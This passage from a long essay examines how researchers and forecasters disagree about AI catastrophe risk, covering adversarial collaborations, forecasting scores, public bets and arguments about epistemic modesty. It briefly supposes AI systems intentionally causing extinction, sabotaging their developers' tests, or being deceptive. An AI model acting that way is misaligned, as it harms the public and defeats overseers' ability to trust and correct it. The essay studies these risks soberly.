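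Rosenberg and colleagues wonder how much of the dispute comes from "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" and how much from explicit argument. A few participants, from both sides, appealed to reasons they could not or would not fully share. One sceptic distrusted theoretical arguments after discussing many thought experiments at college, and another doubted the scarier scenarios partly because they knew how hard it is to keep machines running. A concerned participant thought that cleverly combining existing methods could lead to superintelligence, but was "not comfortable with speculating in much more detail" in front of so many people.

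### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes: human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being. The participants' median probabilities that at least one of these would happen were as follows.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
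| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The organisers calculated each median separately, so the rows do not add up exactly.)

The groups' odds differ by a factor of about 6.5 for the period before 2100 but only 1.6 for the whole thousand years. But they may have different outcomes in mind when they give similar thousand-year estimates. A sceptic might be thinking of widespread misery three centuries from now, and a concerned participant of everyone dying in 2050. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%.

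Both groups also expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Sceptics argued that the last few tasks could be the hardest, that robots would lag behind software and that people might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. Early access to an unreleased model gives an insider little evidence about whether any of these obstacles will hold.

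### How much 22 people can show

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the two medians don't show how common either opinion is among experts. They also looked for people who would be pleasant to work with. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants, and others came from a wider search. These participants may have been unusually good at explaining the case for danger, but they may also have shared assumptions that a different group would have questioned.

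The project took place in the spring of 2023. Participants had only just seen GPT-4, and some of them might answer differently now.

The figures for cruxes depend on people predicting their own reactions, which they may do badly. One question was about two separate events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. When the concerned spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after such events was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered theirs during the project because governments were paying attention.

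Very small probabilities may also be unreliable because they depend on how the question is asked. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement cites a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk fell about a millionfold when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants. Even so, the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% may not mean much.

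### Adversaries in other sciences

Scientists in other fields rarely give up their theories after an adversarial collaboration either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough.

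These scholars had all finished or nearly finished a project and were describing themselves, so the true rate of change may well be lower. (Tetlock also helped run both AI projects and has long promoted the method.) The figures are also hard to compare with those from the AI collaboration, where 15 of the 22 participants changed their number for reasons other than a typing error, but often only slightly.

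Participants in these collaborations may keep their views for reasons other than stubbornness. A neutral referee of several collaborations told Isch and colleagues that nobody had entirely changed their mind, but that the results hadn't warranted it because both sides had usually exaggerated. In psychology, two theories can each be right under different conditions, but the AI dispute leaves less room for that because AI either will or won't cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

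The scientists also had the advantage that they could agree on an experiment, run it and look at the results together, whereas the AI participants could mostly just talk and choose events to watch for. Isch and colleagues recommend that adversaries write down beforehand what each result would mean for their beliefs, because this makes it harder to cling to a failed theory. The AI participants did this for more than 30 events. Most of these will have happened or not by the end of 2030, and anyone can then compare the participants' opinions with what they said they would think.

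## Near-term predictions and bets as tests of insight

Van Inwagen eventually learns from his wife whether she was angry, and a claimed insight into AI can be checked in a similar way if it improves forecasts of near-term events. An engineer who can't explain her hunches can still write down probabilities for others to score. Nobody can build a forecasting record on the arrival of human-level AI, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away.

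### How to score a forecast

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The rule rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes 70% expects an average score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100%.

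The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is more useful for comparing two people, because the difference between their scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

ratio = probability A gave to what happened ÷ probability B gave to what happened

If A gave an event a 60% chance and B gave it 30%, and the event happened, A had given it twice the probability that B did. An observer who had thought A and B equally likely to understand the subject should now favour A by two to one. Forecasters call each doubling of these odds one bit.

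Confident people have more to lose under this rule. If A says 20% and B says 0.12%, the ratio is 167 in A's favour if the event happens, but only 1.25 in B's favour if it doesn't.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, the answers were known for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on subjects from renewable energy to nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results, which came out that September. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

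Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued.

The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. The most accurate participants should have been more worried about extinction than the rest if that worry came from better foresight, or less worried if it came from poor judgement, neither of which appeared. But the test was weak, because only some of the questions concerned AI, and luck affects scores on 38 questions enough to hide a modest correlation.

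The experts did better on four AI questions. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

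Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which probably overstates the evidence that the experts understood AI better. Multiplying is correct only if the results are independent, and a model that improves at competition problems usually improves at exams too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that scores on five other benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability.

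A simple model shows how much this matters. In it, AI progress could have been fast or slow, and both groups gave each result an 80% chance if progress was fast and a 5% chance if it was slow. The experts' average forecast for the four results was 24.6%, which fits the model if they gave fast progress a 26% chance. The superforecasters' average was 9.7%, which fits if they gave it about 6%. The experts would then have given all four results together a 10.7% chance and the superforecasters 2.6%, a ratio of about four. The four results mostly confirmed, repeatedly, one good judgement the experts had made about the speed of progress.

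Even that judgement might partly reflect a general optimism about technology. Climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about their own field, and their forecast was less accurate. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

The experts' success should change anyone's estimate of the danger only a little. An observer who thought the two groups equally likely to be right would have put extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.7%, halfway between the experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. If she now favours the experts by four to one, she should move to 2.5%. Favouring them by 65 to one would take her to just under the experts' 3%, which this method can't exceed. Both calculations assume that people who were right about exam scores are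 equally likely to be right about extinction.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Some of the people who worry about AI have forecast its progress well. Epoch AI analysed a survey of 421 forecasters, most of whom had heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or on X. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would cause something as bad as extinction. They predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, would reach 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 40.7%. They underestimated AI's hacking skills and expected leading AI companies to earn about half as much as they did. They also overestimated how much the public would worry.

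That survey had no matching group of sceptics. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 made bolder forecasts for benchmarks than those who expected them later, but did no better.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups over 18 months. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This somewhat supports the idea that insiders can see how fast the work is going, although Todd was judging public remarks, which are easier to score generously than numerical forecasts.

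AI researchers as a group have also made some very large forecasting mistakes. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had been bolder than most forecasters on FrontierMath, but he had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

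Superforecasters have since caught up with the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Respondents predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a new model had reached 3.1 hours. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts do.

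*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most forecasters, by contrast, underestimated progress. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged over categories. By October 2026, Todd put the pace at 70% to 90% and ranked the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

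This is a good result for such a detailed story, and better than it looks, because Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI but put their median dates somewhat later. But the scenario mostly describes one path without giving probabilities for the alternatives, so however closely events follow it, nobody can use it to calculate a likelihood ratio between its authors' views and their critics' views.

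### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Olympiad

After his conversations with Yudkowsky in November 2021, Christiano set out the terms of a bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

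In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or the internet. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

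Christiano had worked out the score in advance. If his forecast is taken as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%, an AI winning gold doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky, which is one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Christiano at first wrote that Yudkowsky's weight as a forecaster should double if an AI won gold. He later withdrew this as a recommendation, because neither man had thought carefully about the question. One reader suggested increasing Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%.

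A factor of two seems too high for judging their wider dispute. Christiano called the question a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods of proving theorems. Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, at 16%, and it isn't clear how distinctive that estimate was. Another reader believed most people working in deep learning would have given a higher probability, but the experts in the 2022 tournament gave a similar event only 8.6%.

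Christiano's preparation is still a good model. He wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI's abilities suddenly increase, from 30% to 50%. This let readers see how the result should change his view, and made it harder for him to decide afterwards that it didn't matter.

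Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for other disagreements but found none that events would clearly settle in time. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth but could not see how to pay Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky won, because that would become clear only when the end was close.

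### Betting on the end of the world

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks fears of AI are fanciful, bet Yudkowsky that AI outside human control would not end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid his $100 in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect after the world ended. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if biological humans are still on its surface. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world.

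With an ordinary bet, nobody would be left to pay Yudkowsky if he were right. Caplan therefore paid him in advance, so Yudkowsky can spend the money before any catastrophe.

The price depends on more than the probability of doom. Let p be the chance that AI ends the world by the deadline, T the 13 years before repayment, and r the yearly rate, after inflation, at which someone prefers money now to money later. The bet breaks even for that person when:

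100(1 + r)^T = 200(1 − p)

The left side is what $100 today is worth to them in 2030 terms, and the right side is the average repayment. Someone with no preference for having the money early breaks even at a 50% chance of doom. The break-even probability falls to 35% if they discount later money at 2% a year, and to zero at about 5.5%. Yudkowsky expects to gain if his probability of doom is above his own break-even point, and Caplan expects to gain if his is below his own. So someone might take Yudkowsky's side because they expect the world to end, or just because they are short of money.

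Caplan saw his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his money by investing it elsewhere. The chance of doom doesn't affect his choice between the two, because an investment would be as worthless as the bet after the end of the world. It doesn't affect a pessimist's choice either if he can get a long bank loan, because that would also go unpaid if everybody died. If the bank charges less than 5.5% above inflation, he should borrow from the bank instead of taking the bet, however sure he is that the world will end.

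This may explain why so few people have taken Yudkowsky's side. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* says that none of Yudkowsky's many followers had tried to make the same bet before Greg Colburn, who took $250 and will owe $500 on the same date as Yudkowsky. The others may still believe what they say, since the terms are unattractive to anyone who can borrow cheaply. Colburn agreed to double the money in less time than Yudkowsky had, so he is paying an even higher rate.

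The world's survival would be only weak evidence about who was right. If the world survives past 2030, someone who gave a 20% chance of doom by then would lose to a sceptic by only the ratio of 1.25 calculated earlier. If it doesn't survive, nobody will be left to record that the pessimist was right, so the public record of such bets can only favour the sceptics.

Either side can collect on a bet about a less final event. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a wager between Caplan and Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on whether the world economy will change dramatically by the end of 2044. Karnofsky would win $5,000 if it does. But he hasn't decided whether the change will be wonderful or terrible, so a win would show that AI was powerful without showing that it was dangerous.

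### When both sides expect the same near future

Most of the forecasts above test how well someone predicts AI's abilities, but the two camps disagree mainly about what very capable systems will do and whether people can control them. When both sides give an event the same probability, its outcome can't show which of them understands the danger. The best shared crux in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%.

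RE-Bench is a set of research tasks that each take a human about a day. In METR (2025), experts and superforecasters agreed that AI beating people on these tasks would tell them little about whether progress was about to accelerate, because many already expected AI to do so by 2027. According to Epoch AI's figures, a model had passed the human level by the end of 2025.

METR also asked the experts and superforecasters to imagine that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 20.5% chance of progress becoming three times as fast, and the median superforecaster gave 18%. Seeing AI outperform the researchers would be informative for both groups, but it would show that one group had more insight only if that group had given it a higher probability beforehand.

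*AI 2027* made more distinctive predictions about the speed of AI progress than about its danger. It described a company training its model to be helpful, harmless and honest without knowing whether the training had worked deeply. When its authors graded this passage, they called it an easy prediction and noted that it was already true when they wrote it. Someone who expects AI to stay under control could have made the same prediction.

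People who expect a catastrophe could reply that their theory is about systems much more capable than today's, so it need not imply anything unusual about next year. That is a fair defence against the charge that events have refuted them. An engineer who says a dam will burst when the water reaches 50 metres isn't wrong if it holds at 20. But the dam holding at 20 doesn't support her either, because everybody expected it. If she wants people to leave their homes, she needs calculations that other engineers can check or a record of being right about other dams.

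Someone who claims a private insight into AI but never derives a prediction that opponents would reject may still be right, but she has given outsiders no special reason to trust her insight. Sceptics are in the same position if they predict only that AI will become more capable and nothing terrible will happen for now, because most people who worry about catastrophe expect that too. A sceptic who believes that developers will keep models under control could estimate how often developers will catch serious misbehaviour before release, and a concerned researcher could give a different estimate.

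Some distinctive forecasts already exist. In the tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The likelihood ratio will be nine in the experts' favour if he does and about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't. However, this question is also about speed.

### What a fair test would settle beforehand

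A fair test should first specify whose insight it is testing. If the claim is that building models gives people a feel for danger, the test should compare builders with equally careful forecasters who have read the same public material but never trained a model. It should also include a computer program as a benchmark. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. If an engineer can't beat a program that has only public information, any insight she may have isn't improving her forecasts. The test should also include forecasts made by extending the current trend, since that method did so well in 2022.

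Each side would then propose questions on which it expects to beat the other, and the organisers would keep those on which the probabilities differ widely. At least half should concern steps towards or away from catastrophe, such as whether models sabotage their developers' tests or whether a new method of supervision still works on the next generation. These questions are often conditional, for example how likely sabotage is if AI takes over most research. Alexander says nobody yet knows how well AI forecasters will do on conditional questions, so the program might be a poor benchmark for them.

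Bets need careful wording. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of AI being capable of gold at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano's final terms required an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano had to explain which version he meant in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. If an AI had first reached gold level in October 2025, the two would have been left arguing about who had won. A neutral person should also decide the results. Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky, which works only because Karnofsky trusts him.

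The organisers should choose the logarithmic score in advance. They should also deal with questions that depend on each other, for example by asking them in sequence, so that participants forecast the first event, learn the outcome and then forecast the second. Someone whose low forecast for MATH proved wrong would raise her forecast for MMLU before it was scored, so she would not lose points four times for one mistake. This lets the organisers multiply the ratios from successive forecasts without assuming that the events are independent.

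The test would also need enough questions. If one side says 60% and the other 40% on every question, and 60% is correct, each question yields about 0.12 bits of evidence on average, so reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 would take about 37 questions. Forecasters with confidential evidence could submit sealed predictions, as long as they opened them all at the end.

Finally, everyone should write down how each possible overall result would change their probability of catastrophe, as Christiano did for the Olympiad. A concerned researcher at 20% might agree to drop to 10% if the sceptics won by a ratio of 20 on the questions about control, and a sceptic at 0.12% might agree to rise to 1% if the sceptics lost by the same ratio. If either refuses to change their probability, the organisers should ask why before the first question, while neither side knows who will win.

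## Keeping a personal judgement while deferring to others

Few researchers are likely to take such a test soon, and in the meantime they have to decide how to respond to people who disagree with them. A concerned researcher who holds firm seems to ignore the sceptics, but if she moves towards them, others may never learn what her own evidence suggested. She can avoid this choice by keeping two estimates, one for her own judgement alone and one for what she believes after taking everyone else's opinion into account.

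### Two numbers

In 2008 a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias complained that there was no accepted term for what people think before they take account of others' opinions. Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, wrote that this opinion is arguably more helpful to know than the one people hold afterwards. Yudkowsky suggested the name "independent impression", according to *Independent impression*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is a personal judgement, as opposed to a considered belief, and may draw on other people's arguments but not on the mere fact that they hold an opinion.

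Suppose three forecasters, Ann, Ben and Cara, start by giving some AI disaster a 1% chance. Ann finds evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Ben and Cara each find separate evidence that halves the odds. Ben and Cara then hear Ann's opinion, trust it, and multiply their own odds by ten.

| | Personal judgement | Considered belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Ben | 0.5% | 4.8% |
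| Cara | 0.5% | 4.8% |

A newcomer who hears the three personal judgements can apply the pooling formula and get 2.5%, which is the right answer given everything the three have found. If she hears only the considered beliefs and treats them as independent, she gets 72%, because she counts Ann's evidence three times. Averaging distorts her answer less, but it still gives her 6.3% instead of 3.4%.

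Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, recommends that people usually report their personal judgement in public and keep their considered belief, which takes account of others' views, for their own use. A reader's comment on the essay describes simulations in which people don't separate the two. They guess a cow's weight in turn, and each announces a blend of their own observation and the average guess so far. The more they defer, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. If everyone's guess is 90% the average so far and 10% their own observation, the first person's observation still makes up about two thirds of the average after a hundred guesses.

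Robin Hanson doubted that people could separate the two numbers so neatly. He asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia would count as his own impression or as a belief taken from others. The same problem arises with AI, since a safety researcher's personal judgement may rest on essays that all her colleagues have read too. Reporting that judgement stops her from passing on their conclusions as her own, but doesn't make her evidence independent of theirs.

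When a survey asks an expert for the probability of extinction, she could give her personal judgement or the estimate she reaches after taking other people's views into account. A researcher who would say 20% on her own evidence and 3% after allowing for the sceptics could honestly give either number. Some of the gap between the two camps may therefore come from people reporting personal judgements, and survey organisers could find out how much by asking for both estimates separately.

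### Lewis's case for modesty

Lewis, who works on biological risks, thinks that a person's own judgement should have hardly any influence on their considered belief. He argues that they should almost always follow the balance of opinion among their peers and superiors, and count their own conviction as one peer's vote.

His argument relies on the same symmetry as the restaurant bill. If Adam is 80% sure a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is equally good at identifying trees, is 40% sure, a bystander who knew only this should say about 60%. Adam has no better reason than the bystander to lean towards Adam. (Lewis accepts that simple averaging is not exactly the right rule.)

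Lewis applies the same reasoning to people who study a disputed subject for months and then side with one camp. An outsider would barely change his mind on hearing that one more well-read amateur had joined the Keynesians. Lewis thinks the amateur should give her own conclusion just as little weight, even though she did the reading herself.

Lewis advises someone with private evidence, such as a new insight, to predict what the experts would believe if they had it too, allow for her own fondness for it, and adopt that prediction as her belief. If she can publish the insight, she will find out whether her prediction was right. Lewis also passes on an idea for a bet between a supporter and a doubter of an unorthodox argument. They have an expert read it for a fee, which the supporter pays if the expert isn't persuaded and the doubter pays otherwise.

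The adversarial collaboration on AI risk came close to running this test. The sceptics' median estimate hardly moved after weeks of reading and discussion. A concerned researcher who had expected the arguments to bring sceptics up to 5% should conclude that the arguments are less persuasive than she thought, or at least less persuasive to people unlike her. The test is harder to apply to evidence she cannot share. If the evidence is a confidential result, she can check how experts reacted when a lab published something similar. But she can only guess how experts would react if they had the same hunch as her, and she will probably guess that they would agree with her.

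Lewis's approach also requires her to choose the experts. He admits this can be difficult and gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wanted to know whether a vastly more powerful explosive was possible. Most explosives specialists would have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. In the AI dispute, the choice might be between superforecasters, machine learning researchers and safety researchers, who give very different answers. When experts remain divided and nobody can tell which camp is better placed to judge, Lewis recommends having little confidence in any answer.

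Deferring to others would require sceptics to change their estimates at least as much as people who are concerned about AI catastrophe. LeCun would have to multiply his estimate by at least 500 to match the 5% median in Grace and colleagues' survey.

Lewis's view also seems to undermine itself. He concedes that most philosophers of disagreement reject views like his, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. He responds by exempting the principle of modesty from itself, which he admits is inelegant.

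### Yudkowsky's case against it

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year as Lewis's essay, Yudkowsky argued that trust in experts should depend on whether the system they work in rewards them for being right. Traders who notice that a share is too cheap can make money by buying it, so an amateur shouldn't expect to find one. The governors of the Bank of Japan had no comparable incentive, so Yudkowsky thought an amateur who read good economics blogs could be confident that the bank was keeping money too tight. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a response to the book, summarises its advice as to think through such incentives case by case instead of following a general rule about trusting experts.

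Yudkowsky also objected to people judging their own reliability only as members of some broad group. Roughly a third of people are asleep at any moment, and dreamers often believe they are awake. Someone who considered only her belief that she is awake would have to put the chance that she is dreaming at about a third, but she has better evidence and should use it. Similarly, he thought, a person who has studied probability and practised correcting her biases should not rate herself as just another person who thinks she reasons well.

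He is right that people should use everything they know about themselves. But people can tell waking from dreaming because they have experienced both and know how they differ, whereas a false argument can feel just like a sound one to someone who has accepted it. Training in probability is a reason to trust her more only if people with that training are right more often.

In *Hero Licensing* (2017), Yudkowsky treats his own work on AI as a case study for the book's ideas. His reasoning about incentives applies to the field. Machine learning researchers earn promotion for successful models and papers, and nobody loses a job over a bad estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100. That is a good reason to give their opinions on the subject less weight. But safety researchers aren't rewarded for accurate estimates of that risk either, so the argument about incentives doesn't answer the question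 Lewis asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" Yudkowsky himself warned in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, that careless readers "will detect inadequacy every time" they look for it.

Yudkowsky defers to particular people. He once disagreed with his colleague Anna Salamon about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning time or money they have already spent and can't recover. She wanted to improvise a session, but he insisted on a carefully written script, which took a couple of months and failed. He had listened to her reasons and still trusted his own judgement over hers, and he has been slower to overrule her since. Researchers on both sides of the AI dispute could record cases like this, where two people heard each other out, still disagreed, and one turned out to be right. Yudkowsky's win over Christiano in their forecasts about AI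 and the Mathematical Olympiad would be a minor example.

### Whether research needs stubborn people

A researcher who follows Lewis's advice may decide that her own theory is probably wrong and stop working on it. If everyone did this, nobody would discover when the majority was mistaken. Lougheed bases an argument for holding firm on this worry, developing a suggestion by the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He argues that a researcher may rationally keep her belief even though a peer disagrees, if she reasonably expects that keeping it will lead to discoveries. He adds that she must give it up once she knows of reasons that ought to convince her she is mistaken, though he admits that this condition is vague.

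One of Lougheed's examples is the nineteenth-century doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, who ordered medical students to wash their hands in chlorinated lime before delivering babies. The rate of childbed fever in his division fell to 1.27%. Most doctors rejected his explanation, and nobody could yet detect the bacteria that would have proved him right. Lougheed thinks medicine would have suffered if Semmelweis had given way to his peers. It probably would have, but Semmelweis had seen the number of cases fall, which was a better reason for his belief than the prospect of future discoveries. People also select stories like his in hindsight, and seldom write about the stubborn doctors who were wrong.

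David Christensen anticipated the argument and accepted that research might benefit from "irrationally high levels of confidence". He thinks this makes the confidence useful but no better supported. The philosopher Selim Berker illustrates the difference with an atheist scientist who can get a grant from a religious organisation only by sincerely believing in God. The grant would lead her to many true beliefs about other subjects, but that is no evidence that God exists.

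Lougheed replies that expected discoveries are also reasons of the kind that bear on knowledge, and tentatively proposes giving them the same weight as present evidence, except when the belief conflicts with the believer's own view of the evidence. But suppose a concerned researcher and a sceptic both expect holding firm to help them make discoveries. The researcher would then have a reason to stay at 20% and the sceptic to stay at 0.12%, although neither expectation has anything to do with how likely a catastrophe is. Christensen's objection therefore seems right, at least for anyone who wants an accurate probability.

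Researchers could perhaps get the same benefits by defending ideas they don't believe. Lougheed doubts this, and cites experiments in which groups with genuine disagreements performed better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. If he is right, research may depend partly on overconfident people, and outsiders should allow for this when judging their estimates.

### How a community can agree too soon

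The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models to study how contact between scientists affects what they discover. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes the basic version, in which scientists choose between a familiar method that works half the time and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. They start with random degrees of confidence in the new method and use whichever method they think is better. They then learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If the new method is better but a run of bad luck convinces everyone that it is worse, they all stop using it and never discover their mistake.

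Sharing results can make it more likely that everyone gives up on the better option. Suppose three teams each try a new treatment on ten patients. It works 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the old one, and each team abandons it if fewer than half of the patients it knows about recover. If the teams share their results, they all see the same 30 patients, and there is about a 10% chance that they all give up. If each team sees only its own ten, each has a 17% chance of giving up, but the chance that all three do is less than 1%, and any team that continues can later persuade the others.

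Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, although it then takes longer to reach the right answer. Stubbornness can have the same effect as poor communication. But in a passage from his 2010 paper, quoted in notes titled *transient diversity*, Zollman warns that combining the two keeps scientists divided for too long and is worse than either alone.

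These results depend on the details of the model. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2017) argues that limiting contact helps only under a narrow range of conditions, mainly when the problem is hard. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran the model on a record of real social contacts, and the simulated community never settled on the wrong answer. A comparison community in which everyone was connected to everyone else did, but only on harder problems. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) points out that whatever keeps researchers divided can also delay their agreement on a good theory.

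Zollman's models fit research on making AI safe better than the dispute over catastrophe, because nobody can run repeated trials of human extinction. A method for detecting deceptive AI might fail its first few tests by chance, and it would be a pity if every lab then dropped it. But the scientists in his models test only the method they believe in, whereas a real funder can pay a team to keep testing one that everybody doubts.

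### Acting without being sure

If 100 research teams all worked on the most popular way to control AI, they might have a 60% chance of success. Moving ten of them to a minority idea might reduce that chance only to 59%, because the last few teams add little. If the minority idea has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one approach works rises to about 61%. The ten teams' work is therefore worthwhile, even if they agree with everyone else that their idea will probably fail.

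People making decisions for a whole country have more reason to defer, because their mistakes affect everybody. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories to nudge his profession towards the truth, but says he should carry out the consensus policy if he became dictator. An official who privately fears AI, or thinks the fear absurd, should likewise base decisions on a considered belief rather than on that private view. The considered belief can justify precautions even if it gives catastrophe a low probability.

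Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone in a country of 50 million people, and a precaution would reduce its probability by a tenth. The table shows the average cost per life saved if the precaution costs $10 billion or $1 trillion.

| Probability of catastrophe | Lives saved on average | Cost per life at $10 billion | Cost per life at $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $1 million |
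| 1% | 50,000 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| 0.12% | 6,000 | $1.7 million | $167 million |
| 0.01% | 500 | $20 million | $2 billion |

American regulators typically value preventing one death at a little over $10 million. By that standard, the cheaper precaution is worth the money at both the concerned group's estimate of 20% and the sceptical group's 0.12%, so a government could adopt it without deciding which group is right. Only someone with an estimate as low as LeCun's would reject it. The trillion-dollar precaution is worth the money at 20% but not at 1%.

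These calculations assume that the precaution works equally well whoever is right, which sceptics may deny. They also leave out any harm it does, such as delaying a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. A long halt to AI development could cost a lot of money and cause this kind of harm. Before ordering one, a government would need to know whether the people who estimate 20% have evidence that would persuade others who saw it.
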